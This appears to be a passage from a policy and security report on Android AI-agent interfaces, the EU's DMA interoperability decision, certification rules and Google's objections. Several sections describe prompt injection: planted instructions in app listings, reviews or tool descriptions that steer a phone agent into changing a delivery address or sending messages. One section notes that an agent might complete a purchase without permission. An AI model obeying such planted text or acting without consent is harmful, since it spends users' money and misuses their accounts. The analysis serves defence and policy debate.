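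| **What the app learns** | That someone tapped | Which agent made the request | That an agent used a tool |

Named actions are much easier to check than taps, which specify only a position on the screen. A request to place an order could include the delivery address as a labelled value, so a program outside the model could compare it with the address the customer gave without having to work out what a button does.

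Screen automation is still useful because most apps may never offer a complete set of functions. A delivery company might let an assistant search its menus but not cancel an order, and a small developer might offer no functions. Gemini already combines the two approaches. According to Google's help page, it uses a connected app, meaning one linked to Gemini through a separate integration, if that can complete the task, and otherwise uses screen automation.

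Combining App Functions with Computer Control weakens developers' ability to refuse agents. If a delivery company doesn't offer a function for placing orders, an assistant with Computer Control may still be able to open the app and tap the button. The refusal then makes ordering slower and less reliable but doesn't prevent it. This gives developers a reason to offer functions, since they at least learn which agent is ordering. But an app that earns money from ads would lose the screens where it shows them if agents used functions instead.

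### Which assumptions have become rules

The new Android interfaces replace some of the six assumptions with rules that the system enforces:

| Assumption | What Android enforces | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The connecting program is trusted | Only approved agents get access | An approved agent can still make mistakes |
| 2. Use is temporary or confined | Computer Control works in sessions, for named apps | A user who chooses "always allow" may not see the question again |
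| 3. Text is information | Nothing | The agent may obey planted text |
| 4. Nothing else interferes | Computer Control has its own display and input devices | How well these resist a malicious app |
| 5. A person is watching | The phone must be unlocked when a session starts | Nobody has to watch after that |
| 6. Input represents the user's will | App Functions tells the app which agent is acting | The agent may have misunderstood the user |

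The change to assumption 4 is probably the most useful in practice. A Computer Control session returns each screenshot directly to the assistant and enters text through a system function. This should prevent the altered screenshots and intercepted broadcasts that affected ADB-based agents. The framework also removes the host computer as a target for attack.

utzcoz examined the framework's code and did not attack a phone. The analysis is therefore good evidence of which rules exist, but weaker evidence of how well they work against a malicious app that draws over the screen or runs an accessibility service.

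### Planted instructions remain a risk

Virtual displays, App Functions and WebMCP don't stop an agent from following instructions in the text it reads. A restaurant's listing looks the same on a virtual display as on a real one, including any instructions in it. A function that fetches restaurant reviews through App Functions or WebMCP returns whatever strangers wrote in them. A malicious website could also put an instruction in the description of a WebMCP tool, which the agent reads to decide whether to use the tool.

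The limit on apps reduces the harm. Most of the attacks that Deivasigamani and colleagues tested depended on opening the phone's settings, so Computer Control in strict mode would block them unless the user had approved the settings app for that session. It would not block an instruction to change the delivery address, because the agent needs the delivery app for its task. A session with several apps is riskier, because text in a restaurant's listing could lead the agent to send a message from the messaging app.

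In its May 2026 account, Google wrote that it was still building into Android new safeguards against prompt injection, similar to those in Chrome's browsing agent. It said Gemini was designed to require confirmation before purchases. On its help page, however, Google warns that Gemini might mistakenly complete a purchase without permission, and that the safeguards "don’t guarantee protection against all risks". Google is probably cautious partly because Gemini, not Android, decides when to ask about a purchase.

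### The EU decision of 16 July 2026

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a European Union law for the largest digital platforms, known as gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to let other companies' products work with the features of its operating system. In January 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the law, began to specify what this means for AI assistants on Android. It consulted on draft measures from 27 April to 13 May and adopted the final decision on 16 July.

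The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers named after Google's parent company, lists 11 features that Google must open. For five of them, Google may require an assistant to meet eligibility conditions first:

| Purpose | Features that Google must open | Eligibility conditions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an assistant | A long press on the home button; an always-on wake word | No |
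| Understanding context | Data that apps store on the phone; context-aware suggestions | Yes |
| Understanding context | Live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Acting | App Functions; screen automation; changing system settings | Yes |
| Using the phone's resources | The AI models on the phone; an assistant's own models; running in the background | No |

Google must offer all of this free of charge, both on its own Android devices and on other manufacturers'. A rival's access must be as effective as Google's, without unnecessarily cumbersome settings, and Google cannot require the rival to be the phone's default assistant. When Google adds to one of the features, rivals must get the addition at the same time as Google's own services. This last rule matters for screen automation, which is still a beta feature in Gemini and likely to change.

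The Commission's case rests on equal access. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices, and the Commission found that the ability to act in other apps was available almost exclusively to Gemini. The Commission describes Computer Control as reserved for Google's services. Android Developers describes it as open to any assistant that a manufacturer preinstalls, but a rival would still need a manufacturer's agreement.

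Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, argued in a working paper that rivals need regulation to get equivalent access, because individual antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, welcomed the decision, saying Android users would otherwise have only Gemini as a system-level assistant.

The decision is legally binding, but it is not a finding that Google broke the law. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that proceedings of this kind clarify an obligation and cannot lead to fines.

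### When rival assistants can apply

For the five features with eligibility conditions, a rival will need a certificate. Google and independent third parties will assess whether an assistant meets standards for privacy, security and integrity. The Commission set these dates:

- By 1 February 2027, Google must publish draft terms for consultation.
- By 1 May 2027, it must publish the final terms and start accepting applications. It then has four weeks to complete each assessment.
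- By 1 August 2027, Google must implement the measures, in Android 18.
- By 1 August 2028, in Android 19, phones must be able to listen for several assistants' wake words at once.

A company that applies on the first day should have an answer by 29 May, about nine weeks before the deadline for screen automation. That leaves some time to fix a problem and apply again, but not much if Google changes the terms substantially after the consultation.

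The certification scheme was added after the April draft, which set deadlines in early 2027, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis that compares the draft with the final measures. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* described a simpler principle, that apps users install should have the same access as preinstalled ones, with no extra friction.

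Much of the early criticism therefore concerned a more open plan than the one the Commission adopted. Apple (2026) told the Commission in May that the draft measures would create unjustifiable risks to privacy and security. Apple has an interest in the outcome, because the Commission made a similar decision about the iPhone in 2025. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that the draft did not adequately account for the risks of giving third parties privileged access to screen automation and sensor data. It also warned that the measures could weaken competition between Google and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic by removing one of the ways Android stands out.

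### Google's security objections

Google responded to the final decision on 5 August. Two of its Android security executives argue in the post *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026) that the measures undermine Android's security model. Twelve people from outside Google co-signed the post, most of them from security companies, testing laboratories and certification bodies. The post describes them as supporting its call for the Commission to consult security experts, so they do not necessarily endorse every technical claim in it.

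Kleidermacher and Liderman's argument is about who should vet third-party assistants, and they do not dispute that these assistants could be useful. Manufacturers can already choose AI companies to work with and examine their products, while apps such as ChatGPT and Claude run in the ordinary sandbox. An unvetted agent with system-level access could do serious damage if it followed a planted instruction.

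Research on phone agents supports this concern, but the concern also applies to Google's assistant, because Gemini reads the same restaurant listings as a rival would. Better vetting could keep out careless developers and agents with known weaknesses, but it would not make any language model immune to planted text. The post's fraud figures, such as worldwide scam losses of $442 billion in a year, mostly cover scams in general and do not show how much screen automation would add.

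Google's Kleidermacher and Liderman object that the certification scheme does not cover live access to the microphone, camera and screen content, and the European Commission's own list confirms this. The Commission relies on user consent instead, giving rivals this data under the same conditions for consent and awareness as Google. Consent protects less well than certification against an app that lies about its purpose, as the history of accessibility malware shows.

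The post also points to a conflict with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires products to be secure by design and by default. The Commission replies that this law and the EU's data protection rules still apply, and that the DMA lets gatekeepers take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect their systems. These replies leave unclear how Google should act if opening a feature makes a phone harder to secure.

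### The disputed user bypass

The most serious claim in Kleidermacher and Liderman's post is that the Commission requires a way for users to bypass certification, which would let them give any app access to screen automation.

The European Commission's questions and answers do not mention a way for users to bypass certification. They describe eligibility conditions that limit access to qualifying third parties, and a choice for users over which assistants may use each feature. Wolters Kluwer discusses the certification rules paragraph by paragraph and does not mention a bypass either. A bypass would be a large exception for both to leave out. But neither reproduces the full measures, and Google took part in the proceedings, so these omissions do not disprove Google's claim. Until the wording of the measures confirms the bypass, it is best treated as Google's interpretation.

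If the bypass exists, criminals could trick people into granting screen automation, as RedHook's operators already do with accessibility access. A warning dialog would probably stop only some victims.

There is also a case for letting users decide whether to allow uncertified agents. Without a bypass, an open-source project that cannot afford certification would have no legitimate way to use Computer Control, and its users would have to keep relying on ADB or accessibility services, which have fewer limits. An uncertified agent in a visible session with one approved app could be safer than the same agent with an accessibility service that reads everything. The balance depends on details such as whether the bypass would still enforce the list of apps and whether Google could switch it off for a known malicious app.

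### Who controls certification

Wolters Kluwer criticises the decision from the opposite direction, arguing that certification gives Google back much of the control the DMA was meant to remove. The five features that need a certificate are the ones that let an assistant understand what is happening on the phone and act on it, so a rival cannot match Gemini until it passes a test that Google helps to run.

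The analysis raises three main concerns about that test:

- The conditions are hard to measure. An assistant must, for example, be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and Google has to define what that means.
- Google approves the outside organisations that can issue certificates. It can revoke any certificate, and it appoints the body that hears appeals.
- Google can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause immediate harm to users. The measures do not specify how strong that evidence must be.

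These powers are in tension with the Commission's 2025 decision on Apple, in which it said that a gatekeeper could not have discretion over who benefits from access. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the Commission probably sees AI agents as riskier than the headphones, watches and other connected devices in the Apple case. That would be a reasonable distinction, since faulty headphones cannot place orders or empty a bank account.

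Google and its legal critic describe the same scheme differently. Kleidermacher and Liderman write that outside certifiers could grant access "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers", and that Google must keep the power to approve, suspend and revoke. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google can already suspend and revoke, and it chooses the certifiers. The remaining disagreement seems to be about who approves each assistant. Google wants the final decision, while the measures let an approved certifier make it.

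An outside certifier would give a rival some protection if Google were slow or unfair. It would need expertise, because testing an agent against planted instructions is harder than checking that an app encrypts its data. Attacks that adapt to a defence often succeed where standard ones fail. A new version of the model can also behave differently from the one that passed, so an assistant that passes in May 2027 may need new tests before August.

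Outsiders may also have trouble judging whether Google complies. The April draft would have required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports. The final measures require this only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission requests public versions of the others. Wolters Kluwer adds that several measures no longer require Google to provide a particular programming interface, only an equivalent result. This gives Google's engineers more freedom, but rivals can no longer just check whether a promised interface exists. They have to show that Android makes their assistants work less well than Gemini.

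### Alphabet's court challenge

Alphabet and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the decision in full or in part. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as T-639/26. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google is also fighting the order to share search data, which the Commission issued on the same day.

Under the EU treaties, challenging a decision in court does not suspend it unless the court orders a suspension. Without such an order, Google has to publish its draft certification terms by 1 February 2027, even if the case is still pending.
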